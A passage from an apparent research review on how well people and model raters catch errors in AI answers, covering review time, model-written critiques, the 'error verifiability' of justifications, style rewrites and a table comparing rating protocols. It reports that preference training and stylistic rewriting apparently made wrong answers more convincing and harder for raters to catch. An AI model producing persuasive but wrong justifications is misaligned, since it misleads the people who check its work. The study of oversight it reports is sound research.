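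But models also write the critiques, which can be persuasive for the wrong reasons. McAleese and colleagues note that style affects which critiques people prefer and that people may struggle to check obscure claims, which is partly why they planted bugs. Raters who had a description of the known bug agreed with one another more about which critiques were good.

### Longer deadlines

None of these experiments gave some raters more time than others, so the effect of a longer deadline is untested. Si and colleagues set no time limit and recorded how long people took. Time was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.10), but among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, more time went with lower accuracy (−0.54). People may take longer when they are unsure, so this doesn't show that careful thought hurts.

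Having plenty of time does not guarantee that raters will catch errors either. The contractors who missed so many planted bugs took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues blame short reviews, gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order, and more time would not fill the gaps in knowledge.

Extra time might help more where the limit is severe, like the three minutes Wen's readers had to check an argument against a long story. An experiment could test this by giving some readers three minutes and others fifteen to judge the same arguments. Developers would also have to pay for the added time. Hwang and colleagues paid their experts about $31 an hour, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each ranking cost roughly $25.

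### Error verifiability

Many chatbot answers include a justification, such as the steps of a calculation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether these justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a quality they call error verifiability.

Nineteen university students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them with the model's reasoning and half with only the final answer. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. With only about 140 judgements of each kind, chance could easily explain the drop, but a large benefit from seeing the reasoning is unlikely. The students were good at mathematics and may have been able to work out many of the answers themselves.

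For their other experiments the researchers used language models as raters and a measure that does not reward blind trust. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. They then take the share that the rater judges correctly with the justification in each group, and average the four:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}})$$

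The labels "accepted" and "rejected" refer to the verdict without the justification. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate but scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

Training on preference data may make errors harder to catch. A stage of this training raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 66% to 82% on school mathematics problems. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught with a justification fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues think that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. It is also possible that the model's remaining errors were on harder problems, an explanation that Wen and colleagues ruled out in their own experiment.

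The researchers also had a model rewrite justifications in three styles (professional, numbered steps and more concise) without changing the reasoning. For the same kind of wrong answer, each style lowered the share of errors that raters caught on school problems by 6 to 19 percentage points. On competition problems, the changes ranged from −4 to +6 points with no clear pattern. This is close to a test of fluency, but the raters were models and none of the rewrites added jargon.

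Adding information worked better than changing the style. In one method, a model compared the answer with alternative answers to the same problem and wrote any doubts into the justification. This raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but did not reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model had to check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by 0.03 to 0.09. The second method resembles a critique because it shows the rater where the errors are.

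The table below compares these protocols with several described earlier. Of all of them, only the follow-up question used by Cruz and Lombrozo has been tested directly against jargon.

| Protocol | Source | Effect measured in people | Fluency or jargon varied? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists instead of crowdworkers | Xu and colleagues | 36 mentions of factuality in 50 explanations, against 20 | No | Weak: groups judged different answers |
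| Programmers judging programming answers | Kabir and colleagues | Missed 39% of wrong answers | No | Weak: 12 people, no comparison group |
| Passages from sources | Si and colleagues | Accuracy 73%, against 59% with the claim only | No | Moderate: clear gain, one small study |
| Model explanation instead of passages | Si and colleagues | Accuracy 87% against 79% when the explanation was right, 35% against 54% when it was wrong | No | Moderate: same study |
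| Explanations for both sides instead of one | Si and colleagues | Accuracy 73% against 87% when the single explanation was right, 56% against 35% when it was wrong | No | Moderate: same study |
| Model-written critiques | Saunders and colleagues | Hidden flaws found 45% of the time, against 27%; more false alarms | No | Moderate: known flaws, one type of task |
| Justification shown with the answer | Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy 80.9%, against 83.6% without it | Style only, with model raters | Weak: 19 people |
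| Longer deadline | None | Untested | – | None |
| Separate score for accuracy | Wu and Aji | Crowdworkers favoured a short correct answer over a long wrong one 40% of the time, against 41% for an overall choice | Length and grammar | Moderate: direct test, no benefit |
| Content units instead of a 1-to-5 score | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | Agreement of 0.75, against 0.22 to 0.35 | No | Good for agreement, weak for style |
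| Expert-written rubric instead of an overall choice | Yang and colleagues | Intended better answer ranked higher 54% of the time, against 67% | Length, for overall choices only | Weak: better answers were nearly always longer |
| Question about the explanation before a second rating | Cruz and Lombrozo | Jargon's effect on circular explanations fell from 0.96 to 0.55 points | Jargon | Moderate: no group that simply rated twice |
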